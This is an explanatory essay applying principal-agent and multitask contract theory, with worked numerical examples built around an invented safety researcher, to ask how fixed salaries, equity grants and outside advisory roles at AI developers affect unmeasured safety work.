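# Fixed Pay, Outside Advisory Work and Unmeasured Safety Effort at AI Developers

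## How AI developer staff are paid and what their safety work consists of

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, employ people to find out how those systems go wrong and to prevent it. Managers can measure some of this work, for example by test scores or deadlines met, but much of it has no such measure. Tying pay to these measures can draw staff away from the unmeasured work. Economists call this the multitask problem, and it also arises in schools and hospitals.

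It is still unclear how two features of a job affect the effort that AI developers' staff put into unmeasured safety work. One is fixed pay, a salary that doesn't change with the person's measured results or the company's value. The other is permission to hold an outside role, which means advising, consulting, teaching or mentoring for someone other than the main employer. No known study has tested these effects on the staff of AI developers, so an answer has to rely on economic theory, experiments and evidence from other occupations.

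Ruth, an invented researcher, works on the safety team of an AI developer for a fixed salary of $350,000 a year. One of her duties is to build a benchmark, a standard set of tests that shows how often a model deceives its users, and to have the scores ready by the launch date. Her manager can see whether and when the scores arrived. Her other duty is to look for failures that nobody has listed yet. She tries odd combinations of tools, reads logs and follows up anything strange, and in most weeks she finds nothing. On alternate Fridays, with her employer's permission, she advises a small non-profit that tests other companies' models. Do her fixed salary and her advisory work each help or harm her search for unlisted failures?

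### Principal, agent and the two duties

Economists call Ruth's employer the principal, the party that wants work done, and Ruth the agent, who does the work and decides how much effort to put into each task. The principal can't watch her every hour, so it can base her pay only on what it observes, which is the benchmark.

Suppose it pays her a salary s plus a bonus for each test suite she finishes before launch. Her pay is then

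w = s + αx

where x is the number of finished suites and α is the incentive strength, the extra pay for one more unit of measured performance. If α is $5,000, an afternoon that yields one more suite earns her $5,000, and an afternoon of looking for unlisted failures earns her nothing extra. The search has no place in the formula because neither side could write it into a contract and later agree on whether she had done it. If Ruth moves her afternoons to the suites, that is effort substitution, and it needs no bad faith on her part.

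Under fixed pay α is zero, so the bonus no longer influences her choice, but nothing in her pay rewards the search either. She does it out of baseline effort, the work a person does willingly without a reward tied to results, or because she expects a manager's judgement to count at the next promotion. A salary that is fixed this year may still jump next year, and if promotions go to the people with the most finished suites, her pay again depends partly on finishing suites, as it did when α was above zero.

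### Why so much safety work leaves no number

When a search for unknown failures succeeds, it often prevents a failure that no one would have seen coming, so a manager learns little from the outcome. Suppose, as an illustration, that a serious failure has a 2% chance of occurring at each launch after a careless search and a 1% chance after a thorough one. Over ten launches, which may be several years of work, the thorough researcher has about a 90% chance of a clean record and the careless researcher about 82%. A clean record is therefore very weak evidence of a thorough search, and a bonus for clean records would usually go to both researchers.

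Credit is also hard to divide. Ruth may notice an odd behaviour, which a colleague then reproduces and an engineer on another team fixes. Reviewing other people's work is also hard to credit, because the finished piece doesn't show what a good reviewer contributed. And some findings have to stay secret, because a clear account of how to make a model help with a weapon would be dangerous. Ruth can't publish such a result, so other employers who might make her an offer never see it.

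Raising doubts is the hardest duty to measure, and it may also be unwelcome. The Spokesman-Review's *Musk’s xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* describes a June 2026 lawsuit in which the engineer Devin Kim claims that an xAI co-founder fired him just before he was to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. These are one side's allegations, but they illustrate a kind of work that has no output measure. Even a manager who wanted to reward objections could hardly pay staff for each one they raised.

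Some safety work can be measured, though. xAI's job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Safety (Alignment)* asks for people to build benchmarks, run projects that collect data from human participants and ship product updates to millions of users, all of which can be counted or dated. Developers can also measure the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, or the hours between a report of a fault and its repair. The same advertisement asks staff to ensure that the company's model, Grok, seeks the truth "even in adverse situations", and nobody can list all of those situations in advance. One job, and often one person's week, contains both kinds of task. Even the countable tasks are only partly measured, since the number of benchmarks does not show whether they test anything that matters.

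Developers count output where they can. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the company's average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that revenue per employee reached $6.6 million over twelve months. Neither figure is a pay formula, but code and revenue have units to count them in, unlike the unlisted failures that Ruth is looking for.

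### Salary, bonus and equity

The advertised salaries are high by ordinary standards. xAI offered $180,000 to $440,000 for its safety post. OpenAI advertised for a Head of Preparedness, a senior post dealing with its models' risks, at $555,000 plus equity, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*. If salary were their only pay, most safety staff would be close to fixed pay.

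Equity means shares in the employer or rights to shares, and it comes mainly in two forms. A stock option lets the holder buy a share later at a price set on the day of the grant, so it gains value only if the share price rises. A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise of a share once certain conditions are met. Both normally vest, meaning that the employee earns them gradually by staying with the employer. Most of Anthropic's RSUs vest over four years of service, and they also depended on the company's listing on the stock market, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*.

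Stock-based pay at OpenAI averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025 across a staff of roughly 4,000, according to Wall Street Journal figures reported by NDTV Profit. That is around 34 times the average at 18 large technology companies in the year before they went public. At OpenAI's British subsidiary, shares made up about two thirds of staff costs in 2025, according to reports on its accounts. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports staff costs of £258 million for an average of 110 people, and BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year* reports that this included £87 million in salaries and £168 million in shares. The London office may not be representative of the whole company, but the proportion suggests that OpenAI's staff are not paid mainly in salary.

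Anthropic's figures are larger still, because its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Staff held options on 1.77 billion shares, at an average purchase price of $2.91, and RSUs for another 1.03 billion. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* multiplied the total by the offer price of $83, divided by 5,300 employees and arrived at nearly $44 million each. This calculation is crude because it ignores what option holders must pay for their shares (about $1 million per employee), counts unvested awards as though people already had them, and spreads the total evenly, though nobody thinks the holdings are even. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* reports an estimate by Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, that about 5,100 employees held more than $1 million and about 2,800 held more than $10 million. Sacra, a research firm, counted only vested equity and estimated that roughly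 2,800 current and former staff had at least $1 million. Both estimates come from models, and The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, a Reuters report, notes that the filing does not disclose individual holdings. On either estimate, equity outweighs salary for a large part of the staff.

Equity pay also extends to staff outside research. The Business Times cites a 2024 advertisement for an administrative post at Anthropic that offered a salary of $140,000 to $190,000 and described equity as "a major component of the total compensation".

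An executive with large equity holdings can appear to be on fixed pay if only one year's figures are considered. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, received $720,250 in 2025, nearly all of it salary, and no new equity, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. But he also held most of a 2024 grant of 14 million options at $1.30 a share, and the full grant was worth roughly $1 billion at the offer price. Salary made up $654,167 of chief executive Dario Amodei's reported $17.96 million in pay.

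Equity may push someone like Ruth only weakly, because its value depends little on her own measured results. Weinberg's *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires* cites a New York Times analysis which found that an employee who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would on average have about $66 million once the options vest. Such an employee earned the gain mainly by joining early. Andrew Benson, Hill's chief executive, likewise said that being early mattered more than being senior, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*.

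Suppose Ruth holds $10 million in shares of a company worth $1.27 trillion, which was Anthropic's value at the close of its first trading day according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). Even if her extra effort on the benchmark added $100 million to the company's value, her shares would gain only about $790. But if she finds a fault that delays a launch, and the share price falls by 5%, she loses $500,000, more than a year's salary. Equity thus gives her almost no reason to work harder on any particular task and a considerable reason to care about a few large decisions, some of which depend on what she finds and whether she reports it. Her shares can also give her a reason to favor safety, since a disaster would destroy their value.

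Vesting gives staff a reason to stay. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, but kept his OpenAI shares. OpenAI has told its employees that it will drop its own six-month wait. Even vested shares may be hard to sell. Anthropic let non-founder employees sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first trading day and a further 35% after the results for 2026, so most of their wealth still moves with the share price. Staff disagree about whether people who evaluate risks should hold such stakes at all.

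Anthropic employees hired before 17 May 2024 may pledge up to half of their vested shares to charity, and the company adds three shares for each one pledged. Later hires may pledge up to a quarter, matched one for one. A pledge removes the private gain from those shares, but a donor who cares about the cause still has an interest in the share price because a higher price makes the gift worth more, and the match multiplies the gift.

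Bonuses are the form of pay closest to α in the formula, but the best-documented recent ones had little to do with measured output. In August 2025 OpenAI gave some research and engineering staff one-off awards, a few worth millions, while Meta was recruiting from the company. Jacobs calls them retention bonuses in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*. Amodei declined to match Meta's offers to his own staff. According to TechRepublic that month, he argued that two equally skilled people should not differ tenfold in pay because a rival happened to pick one of them. So an employee may face an α near zero on any individual task and still have pay that is far from fixed.

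### Who works for fixed pay

Purely fixed pay is the exception at the leading developers but normal at the outside bodies that test their models. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, is part of a government department and has no shares to give staff. Neither does METR, a non-profit that evaluates what AI models can do. Staff at both do much the same searching as Ruth, but have no stake in the companies whose models they test unless they kept shares from an earlier job.

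Cases of pay without equity inside the companies are scattered. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that he had no equity in the company. At Anthropic, Jay Kreps was the only director listed as receiving pay for 2025, and he received $200,000 in cash. Under a new policy described by Financial Express, Anthropic's outside directors will instead get $100,000 a year, committee fees and $325,000 a year in restricted stock units, so people whose job is to oversee the company will receive most of their pay in its shares.

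Dan Hendrycks is the clearest case of token pay. He runs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, and became safety adviser to xAI in 2023. In November 2024 he also became an adviser to Scale AI, a data-labelling company. *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (Goldman, 2024) reported his statement that he held no equity in either company and that Scale AI paid him $12 a year, compared with $1 at xAI. An adviser without equity is less open to the charge of a conflict of interest, which Hendrycks had faced earlier that year over another company. Critics attacked him for investing in Gray Swan, which makes auditing tools for AI models, while he was helping to draft a California bill that they said would create demand for such tools. He answered that he would sell his stake and continue as an unpaid adviser.

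It is uncertain whether Hendrycks still advises xAI under this arrangement. SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a contributor's profile dated 26 April, still lists his xAI role, $1 salary and lack of equity. Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026), a press release of 2 June, confirms that Hendrycks still heads the non-profit but doesn't mention his advisory role at xAI. Kim sued xAI a week later.

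### Outside roles, in two directions

Hendrycks works mainly at a non-profit and advises AI developers on the side, whereas Ruth works mainly at a developer and does side work for a non-profit. The question about divided effort in his case is how much attention he gives xAI, which pays him a dollar as an adviser, while in Ruth's it is whether her Fridays at the non-profit take hours and ideas away from the search or bring new ideas to it.

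Staff of AI developers hold various outside roles, including academic ones. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, divided his time between Google and the University of Toronto for a decade, until he left Google in 2023. Mentoring is especially common in safety research. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has supervised newcomers through MATS, a training programme that pairs them with established researchers. MATS also has mentors from outside the developers, such as Dan Hendrycks.

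Other staff advise funders. The foundation Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 and disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also its technical advisers. Their outside role was connected to their main employer's income, which is a separate concern from time taken from the main job. Public bodies also recruit from the companies. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, joined the US government's National AI Advisory Committee in 2022.

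Of the outside advisory work that salaried staff do, advice to start-ups is the hardest to document, because private companies do not have to name their advisers or disclose what they give them. The Gray Swan case became public largely because of a political fight over a bill, and Hendrycks was not on a developer's payroll. The lack of records matters because start-ups often pay advisers in shares. An employee paid this way would hold equity in a second company, perhaps a supplier or a rival, as well as in their employer.

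## Theory: when a fixed salary protects unmeasured work

Neither Ruth's salary nor her shares pay her noticeably more for one extra test suite. Fixed wages are common even where good measures of the work exist. This was a puzzle in older economic theory, which implied that an employer should pay for whatever part of a person's work it can measure, up to the point where the person bears too much risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, proposed that a reward for one task also draws attention away from the others, so the right reward for a measured task depends on the person's other tasks.

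Their leading example was the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Ruth's benchmark is like the tested skills, and her search for unlisted failures is like curiosity and creative thinking.

### The model

Ruth chooses how much effort t1 to put into the benchmark and how much effort t2 to put into the search. Her efforts have a private cost C(t1, t2), which covers tiredness, boredom and the other things she could have done, all expressed in money. They bring her employer a benefit B(t1, t2). The employer observes neither effort directly. It sees only a noisy signal of the first,

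x = t1 + ε

where ε is a random error with an average of zero and a variance of σ². A suite may be late because Ruth was idle or because a server failed. The search gives no signal at all. (The general model allows any number of tasks and signals, and treats a task without a measure as one whose error has infinite variance.)

Her pay is w = s + α1x, the same formula as before, with a subscript to show that the incentive belongs to task 1. Ruth dislikes risk, and r stands for how strongly. Under the utility function that Holmstrom and Milgrom use, a noisy income is worth its average minus ½rα1²σ², so the job is worth

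s + α1t1 − C(t1, t2) − ½rα1²σ²

to her. The employer doesn't mind risk and receives B(t1, t2) − s − α1t1 on average. Added together, the two sides get

B(t1, t2) − C(t1, t2) − ½rα1²σ²

and the best contract makes this sum as large as possible.

The salary s has dropped out, so it has no effect on what Ruth does once she takes the job. It does determine how the two sides divide the gains and whether she accepts. A raise from $350,000 to $450,000 would not change her search. Within this model, a salary can protect unmeasured work because it is fixed, whatever its size.

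The same two economists had shown in 1987 that straight-line pay is optimal when a person can adjust her effort continuously and her pay depends on the accumulated result. They consider the model best suited to pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year. A failure in an AI system may take longer than that to appear, so the model is somewhat less suited to safety work.

### The best bonus when half the job has no measure

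Ruth works on the benchmark until one more unit of effort costs her as much as it pays. She works on the search until one more unit costs her something, because it pays nothing. In symbols,

C1 = α1 and C2 = 0

where C1 and C2 are the costs of one more unit of each task. Three further quantities describe how those costs change. C11 is the rate at which benchmark work becomes more costly as she does more of it, and C22 is the same rate for the search. C12 is the amount by which benchmark work raises the cost of searching. If C12 is positive the tasks are substitutes: after an afternoon of writing suites, Ruth has less energy for the logs.

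Now let the employer raise α1 slightly. Ruth does more benchmark work, and for each extra unit of it she cuts the search by C12/C22, which brings C2 back to zero. So each extra unit of benchmark work gains the employer B1, the value of that unit, and loses it B2·C12/C22, the value of the search it displaces. The unit also costs Ruth α1 in effort. Her benchmark work responds to the bonus at a rate of 1/(C11 − C12²/C22). At the best bonus, the net gain from that response equals the added cost of risk, rσ²α1, and solving for α1 gives

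α1 = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / (1 + rσ²(C11 − C12²/C22))

The numerator of the bonus formula is the value of the measured task minus the value of the work it displaces. Noise and risk aversion appear only in the denominator, so they can shrink the bonus but can't change its sign.

Suppose that C11 = C22 = 1, C12 = 0.5, rσ² = 1 and B1 = 1. The denominator is then 1.75. If a unit of search is worth as much as a unit of benchmark work (B2 = 1), the best α1 is 0.5/1.75, or about 0.29. If search is worth twice as much, the numerator is zero and fixed pay is best. If search is worth more than that, α1 is negative, which would mean fining Ruth for each suite she finishes. But someone facing a fine could often spoil her own results without effort, and Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that this possibility makes zero the best rate over a range of cases, even when the measure is perfect. In the example, fixed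 pay would then be best whenever search is worth at least twice as much as benchmark work.

A specific cost function shows what happens to effort:

C = ½t1² + ½t2² + ½t1t2 − t1 − t2

The last two terms mean that Ruth enjoys some amount of each task, which is her baseline effort. Under fixed pay her two conditions are t1 + ½t2 = 1 and ½t1 + t2 = 1, and she puts 2/3 into each task. With α1 = 0.5 the first condition becomes t1 + ½t2 = 1.5, and she puts 4/3 into the benchmark and 1/3 into the search. Her total effort rises from 4/3 to 5/3, so a manager would see a busier employee and more finished suites, but her effort on the search halves.

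The table gives the best bonus and the resulting efforts for four values of the search, with the other numbers as before.

| Value of a unit of search (B2) | Best α1 | Benchmark effort | Search effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | −0.29 | 0.29 | 0.86 |

A bonus can therefore be worthwhile even if it reduces unmeasured effort. If the two tasks are equally valuable, the gain in benchmark work outweighs the loss of search. But if search is worth three times as much as benchmark work, a bonus of 0.5 lowers the joint surplus from 3.33 to 2.83, even before counting the cost of risk.

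This argument assumes that C12 is positive. Building a benchmark might instead teach Ruth where models tend to break and make her next hour in the logs easier. With C12 = −0.5 and B2 = 1, the best bonus rises to 0.86 and also increases the search. Whether a fixed salary protects the search therefore depends on C12, which no known study has measured for safety staff. Close to a launch date, when hours are short, a positive C12 seems the safer guess.

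### When fixed pay is best outright

Proposition 1 in the paper has a stronger conclusion but needs stronger assumptions. Suppose how burdensome Ruth finds her work depends only on her total effort, not on how she divides it between the two tasks. Suppose also that she works willingly up to some total T, her baseline effort, and finds each further hour a burden. Finally, suppose the search is essential, meaning that the benchmark is worth nothing to the employer without it. Then the best contract pays a fixed wage, even if Ruth is indifferent to risk.

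The proof compares three kinds of contract:

- With α1 = 0, Ruth is willing to work T hours and doesn't care how she splits them. The employer tells her which split it prefers, and both tasks get done at no cost in risk.
- With α1 above zero, an hour on the benchmark pays something and an hour of search pays nothing, though both tire her equally. She drops the search, and because it is essential, the employer's benefit falls to zero.
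- With α1 below zero, she drops the benchmark. The employer could have had an allocation at least as good under fixed pay by asking for it, without making her income uncertain.

Holmstrom and Milgrom used the result to explain why contracts for home remodelling rarely include a penalty for delay, although delays are common and commercial builders often accept such clauses. Homeowners, unlike commercial buyers, mostly can't specify and inspect quality, so a builder racing a deadline would save time on the details. Another plausible explanation, they conceded, is that homeowners keep changing the design, and each change would void the deadline.

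The result depends heavily on baseline effort. If Ruth did nothing without a reward, a fixed salary would buy neither suites nor search. The result also assumes that she is indifferent between the tasks and follows instructions when she is. If she slightly prefers writing code to reading logs, or thinks that a published benchmark will help her find her next job, she will favor the benchmark even under a fixed salary. Because the model treats all hours as interchangeable, it also implies that a bonus of one dollar per suite would end the search entirely, which is implausible. In the earlier example, where the tasks are only partial substitutes, a small bonus has a small effect, so Proposition 1 is more credible about the direction of the effect than about its size.

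B stands for the employer's benefit. Suppose a unit of search is worth 3 to society but only 0.5 to the company, because other people would bear most of the harm from a missed failure. Under the formula, the company's best bonus is then 0.43, and Ruth's search effort falls to 0.38, compared with 0.67 under fixed pay. The theory gives an employer a reason to choose fixed pay only if the employer values the search highly, so it does not predict that AI developers will choose fixed pay for safety staff.

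Even when fixed pay is the best available contract, it leaves search effort well below what it could be. If search is worth twice as much as benchmark work, for example, Ruth's search effort under fixed pay is 2/3. If her employer could observe and reward both tasks, the best search effort would be 8/3, four times as much. A fixed salary removes a distortion and so protects the searching that Ruth would have done anyway, but it does not reward safety work.

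### Equity as a reward for company value

In Proposition 2, the measured task is producing output for sale, and the unmeasured task is maintaining an asset, such as a machine or the goodwill of customers. An employee works on her employer's asset, while an independent contractor owns hers. If doing both tasks at baseline effort is worth at least as much as the best result from either alone, the best contract for the employee is a fixed wage, because any bonus for output would lead her to neglect the asset. A contractor already gains from the asset's value, so without a strong incentive for output she would put too much effort into the asset and produce too little.

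Fast-food chains fit this pattern. According to the studies that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite, companies such as McDonald's owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue. Managers of company-owned restaurants did much the same job but typically had no explicit incentive pay.

An employee with shares is between these two positions because she owns a small part of the asset. Let e be the fraction of the company she owns and V the company's value. One more unit of either benchmark work or search earns her e times what that unit adds to V. With the cost function above, shares increase her search only if a unit of search adds more than half as much to V as a unit of benchmark work does. If investors never learn of most searches, or if a successful search mainly delays launches, a unit of search may add less than that, or even reduce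 V. Shares can therefore increase or reduce her search, whereas a bonus for suites can only reduce it.

Shares give a single employee very little incentive. Ruth's $10 million holding makes e about 0.000008. Suppose a failure would cost the company $1 billion and outsiders $9 billion, and a careful search makes it one percentage point less likely. The search is worth $10 million to the company and $90 million to everyone else. Ruth's shares gain about $79. If the law made the company pay for all the harm, they would gain about $790, still too little to change how someone on her salary spends a month.

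Because the share price leaves out some of the harm to outsiders, it understates the value of safety work, and this matters more for people with large stakes. A founder who owns 1% of the company would gain $100,000 from the same search, instead of $1 million if the share price reflected all of the harm. Founders and executives also decide whether to launch. Ordinary employees' equity affects their daily split between tasks much as fixed pay does, except in the rare case where a finding could move the share price.

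A small stake may also narrow the search. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, studies an investor who pays an entrepreneur a share of the value of solving a problem. The entrepreneur can put effort into thinking up a new approach or keep working on an old one, and can't tell whether a lack of success means a bad approach or a hard problem. Both sides want success as soon as possible, but the entrepreneur receives only part of its value, and so stays with each approach too long and tries too few. A larger share broadens the search but leaves less for the investor. Under some conditions the best contract tolerates early failure or even rewards it. Wu has inventors and start-ups in mind, but Ruth's odd combinations of tools are also approaches of unknown quality. If thinking up new combinations is tiresome, a negligible share of their value gives her little reason to do it.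 A reward for each failure she finds might broaden her search, but her employer would need to be able to recognise and value each finding.

### Separate jobs for work that is hard to measure

An employer can also change the job instead of the pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom model an employer who divides many small tasks between two identical workers. Every task can be measured, but some much more noisily than others. The two workers should never share responsibility for a task (Proposition 5). Anyone whose pay depends on a noisy measure bears risk and must be compensated for it, so sharing a task would make the employer pay for that risk twice. One worker should get all the hardest-to-measure tasks and the other all the easiest (Proposition 6). Even though the workers are identical, it is best to give the one with the hard-to-measure tasks weaker incentives and a lighter load (Proposition 7).

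The benefit comes from removing temptation. A worker who has only measurable tasks can earn a strong bonus without neglecting anything unmeasured.

An AI developer that followed this advice would split Ruth's job between two teams. One would build benchmarks to a deadline, perhaps with bonuses, and the other, on fixed salaries, would search for unlisted failures. The search team would look less busy, and its managers would have to accept that.

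Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that their model exaggerates an employer's freedom to sort tasks in this way, since the same worker often controls both speed and quality. Ruth, for example, could deliver a benchmark on time that tests nothing important, and her employer cannot make one person responsible for its timing and another for the care that goes into it. Giving the search to a separate team would protect it from the deadline but would not improve the benchmark. The model also leaves out the ways one task can help with another, such as when building a benchmark helps someone see its gaps.

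Proposition 5 applies poorly to checking other people's work because it treats one worker's effort on a task as a perfect substitute for another's. A second reviewer is useful because she may notice what her colleague missed. Separating the teams would also leave company-wide equity in place, so both teams would still hold shares that lose value when a launch is delayed.

### Competition for talent

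The models so far have a single employer that faces no competition for workers. In *Bonus Culture*, Bénabou and Tirole (2016) study what happens when employers compete for talented people. Each worker again has a measured task and an unmeasured one. The unmeasured task includes risk management and cooperation with colleagues, and people do it only out of their own motivation. Workers differ in their talent for the measured task, and only they know how talented they are.

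If companies could observe talent, competition would raise salaries and leave bonus rates at their efficient level. When talent is hidden, a high salary meant to attract the best people attracts everyone else too. A high bonus rate appeals more to able people, because they produce more and so earn more from it. Companies competing for talent therefore shift the pay of able staff from salary to bonus, raising the bonus rate above its efficient level, and those staff move effort away from the unmeasured task. Each company ignores the harm it does to its rivals, which must raise their own bonuses to keep their staff.

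To illustrate the scale with Ruth's cost function, suppose both tasks are worth 1 per unit, the measure is free of noise, and able researchers produce one unit more than the others for the same effort. The efficient bonus rate is 0.5, which leaves 1/3 of a unit of effort for the search. Under perfect competition, the rate for able researchers rises to about 0.90 and their search effort drops to 0.07. This outcome is stable as long as able researchers make up less than about 65% of the workforce. The companies would all be better off if they agreed on lower bonuses, but none would gain by lowering its own first.

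Total welfare in this model is highest at an intermediate level of competition, because intense competition pushes bonuses too high, while a single dominant employer sets them too low for less able workers. If workers have the same talent and differ only in how much they care about the unmeasured task, competition causes no escalation in bonuses.

Bénabou and Tirole cite evidence from several countries and many industries that competition raises the share of pay that depends on performance. For example, Cuñat and Guadalupe found that two deregulations of American banking and finance raised variable pay and lowered fixed pay. Bénabou and Tirole have weaker evidence for the second half of their argument, that escalating bonuses damage unmeasured work. They cite, for example, a 2013 survey in which 26% of finance professionals thought their company's pay plans encouraged staff to compromise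 ethical standards or break the law, but such opinions can't establish that bonuses were the cause.

Pay at AI developers partly fits this model. Companies compete fiercely for researchers, as Meta's offers and OpenAI's retention awards in 2025 showed. But the mechanism works only if pay depends on a person's own measured output, and the value of shares she already holds depends little on her work. A large equity grant therefore does little to separate able applicants from the rest, though it may attract people who are unusually optimistic about the company. Some researchers' talent is also already visible from their well-known work. When a rival pursues one of them, the model predicts a larger fixed payment and no change in the incentive rate, and a one-off retention award looks much like that.

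The model would fit much better if managers based the size of new equity grants on measured output. If a good year of finished suites brought Ruth a $2 million grant and a poor one $1 million, she would have a very strong incentive to finish suites, whatever happened to the share price afterwards. Public pay figures do not show how often managers do this.

In an extension of the model, companies would like to use more long-term rewards, which encourage attention to long-term results, but competition prevents it. Bénabou and Tirole also mention that companies that can't raise bonuses might offer easier terms for leaving or freedom to consult elsewhere. OpenAI's decision to drop its six-month wait for vesting looks like competition of this kind, although most of Anthropic's stock units still vest over four years. On balance, the theory gives a good reason to watch how developers set grants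 and promotions, but much weaker support for claiming that the equity staff already hold draws them away from safety work.

### Mission and professional norms

Every result in favour of fixed pay depends on baseline effort, which the basic model takes as given. This effort may come from belief in an organisation's purpose. Besley and Ghatak, in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, study organisations such as public bureaucracies and private non-profits, whose staff often share their mission. When employer and staff want the same thing, the organisation has less need for strong incentives.

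Suppose Ruth cares more about preventing harm, so that the first unit of search is worth 1.5 to her instead of 1. Under fixed pay she now puts 4/3 into the search and 1/3 into the benchmark, the reverse of the split under the bonus of 0.5. If the company then adds that bonus, she puts 1 into each task. A strong sense of mission can thus offset a bonus, but it can also leave too little effort for the measured task.

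Professional norms can play the same role. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, the motivation for unmeasured work includes a wish to do the right thing, fear of stigma, concern for one's legacy and the risk of personal legal liability. A researcher who would be ashamed to sign off on a careless review has a reason to be careful that isn't in her contract. Her employer didn't create that reason and might find it hard to replace.

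The mission itself matters, however. Some staff may join an AI developer to prevent accidents. Others may be motivated to launch on time because they believe the world will be safer if their company stays ahead of its rivals. Both groups could honestly say that they work there for the sake of safety, but only the first has a higher baseline effort for the search. Besley and Ghatak also warn that a close match between an organisation and its staff can entrench conservatism and resistance to innovation. A safety team could, for example, keep using a familiar testing method after models have become too advanced for it.

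Pay can also affect who joins. Bénabou and Tirole describe a model by Kosfeld and von Siemens in which some workers are selfish and others cooperate as long as their colleagues do. The selfish workers choose jobs with high bonuses and no cooperation, and the cooperative ones choose jobs with weak incentives. If safety researchers sort themselves this way, a team on fixed pay would do more unmeasured work partly because of the people it attracts. Moving an existing team from bonuses to salaries would then achieve less than a comparison with a salaried team suggests.

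## Theory: when outside work draws effort away and when it adds to it

When Ruth's salary is fixed, she searches because nothing else she could do with the hour rewards her more. Outside work can change that, because her alternate Fridays at the non-profit may bring her a fee, contacts who could later hire her, or a feeling that she does more good there than in her main job. Her employer can't measure her searching, so it can't use a bonus for it to compete with those rewards, but it can refuse her permission to do the outside work.

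### When an employer should forbid side work

Holmstrom and Milgrom devote a section of their 1991 paper to this choice. They assume that an employer can ban an activity more easily than ration it. An office can enforce a ban on personal phone calls, for example, but can hardly enforce a limit of 2% of working hours. So the employer decides which side activities to allow, and the employee spends as much time on those as she likes.

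To keep the model simple, they treat all work for the employer as one task with an imperfect measure. An hour of it is worth p to the employer and earns the employee α on average. A side activity brings her a personal benefit v(t) from t hours, and each further hour adds less than the one before. As in Proposition 1, how tiring she finds her week depends only on her total hours, here inside and outside together. She then divides her time so that

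v′(t) = α

where v′(t) is the benefit of one more hour of side work. If that hour is worth more to her than α, she moves it out of her job, and if it is worth less, she moves it back. Her total hours depend on α alone, so permission doesn't make her work longer. Every hour of side work comes out of her hours for the employer.

The employer should allow the activity only if

v(t) > p·t

or, put differently, if the average return on an hour of side work exceeds p. Her benefit counts in the employer's decision because she will accept a lower salary for a job that lets her have it.

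Suppose an hour of Ruth's work is worth $100 to her employer, and t hours a week in an outside role are worth 150t − 5t² dollars to her. She works well over 15 hours a week in total. One more outside hour is worth 150 − 10t to her. Under fixed pay α is zero, so she works outside until another hour is worth nothing to her, at 15 hours. She gains $1,125 and her employer loses $1,500 of work, so the employer should bar the role. If α is $60 an hour, she stops at 9 hours, gains $945 and costs her employer $900, so the employer should allow it. The threshold is an α of $50, at which she spends 10 hours outside and the gain and the loss are both $1,000. In this model, the combination most worth avoiding is therefore a fixed salary with unlimited freedom to consult.

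More generally, the employer should allow exactly those side activities whose average return exceeds p, given the time the employee will choose to spend on them (Proposition 3). More activities qualify when α is higher. An activity's potential value matters less than how much excess time the employee would spend on it. Suppose a second role returns 130t − 1.5t². If Ruth could be trusted to spend the ideal 10 hours on it, she and her employer would together gain $150, compared with $125 from the ideal 5 hours on the first role. But with α at $60, she would spend about 23 hours on it, which would return $2,217 and cost $2,333. Her employer should therefore allow the first role and bar the second, even though the second would be worth more at the ideal hours.

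Proposition 4 lets the employer choose α as well. The best rate is

α = p / (1 + rσ²/(dt/dα))

where t now stands for hours of inside work and dt/dα for the extra inside hours that one more dollar of α brings. As before, r is Ruth's dislike of risk and σ² is the noise in the measure. More noise lowers the best α, and a lower α means that fewer side activities pass the test. The harder inside work is to measure and reward, the tighter the limits on outside work should be.

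In the example, suppose each extra dollar of α makes Ruth work a tenth of an hour more in total. Suppose also that, if she has the first outside role, each extra dollar moves another tenth of an hour from that role to her job. The best contract pays her $67 an hour and allows the role when rσ² is 0.1, but pays $25 and bars the role when rσ² is 0.3. With enough noise, an employer should forbid even side work that it would allow if it could see what its staff were doing.

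Holmstrom and Milgrom compare a salesperson on commission with a bureaucrat on a fixed wage. The salesperson can be given more freedom to do personal business during the day because she loses commissions when she isn't selling. On this view, a bureaucracy's rigid rules are a sensible response to work that is hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom use the same reasoning to explain why electronics companies tend to employ their own sales staff where individual sales are hard to measure. A company can more easily stop an employee than an independent agent from selling other makers' products.

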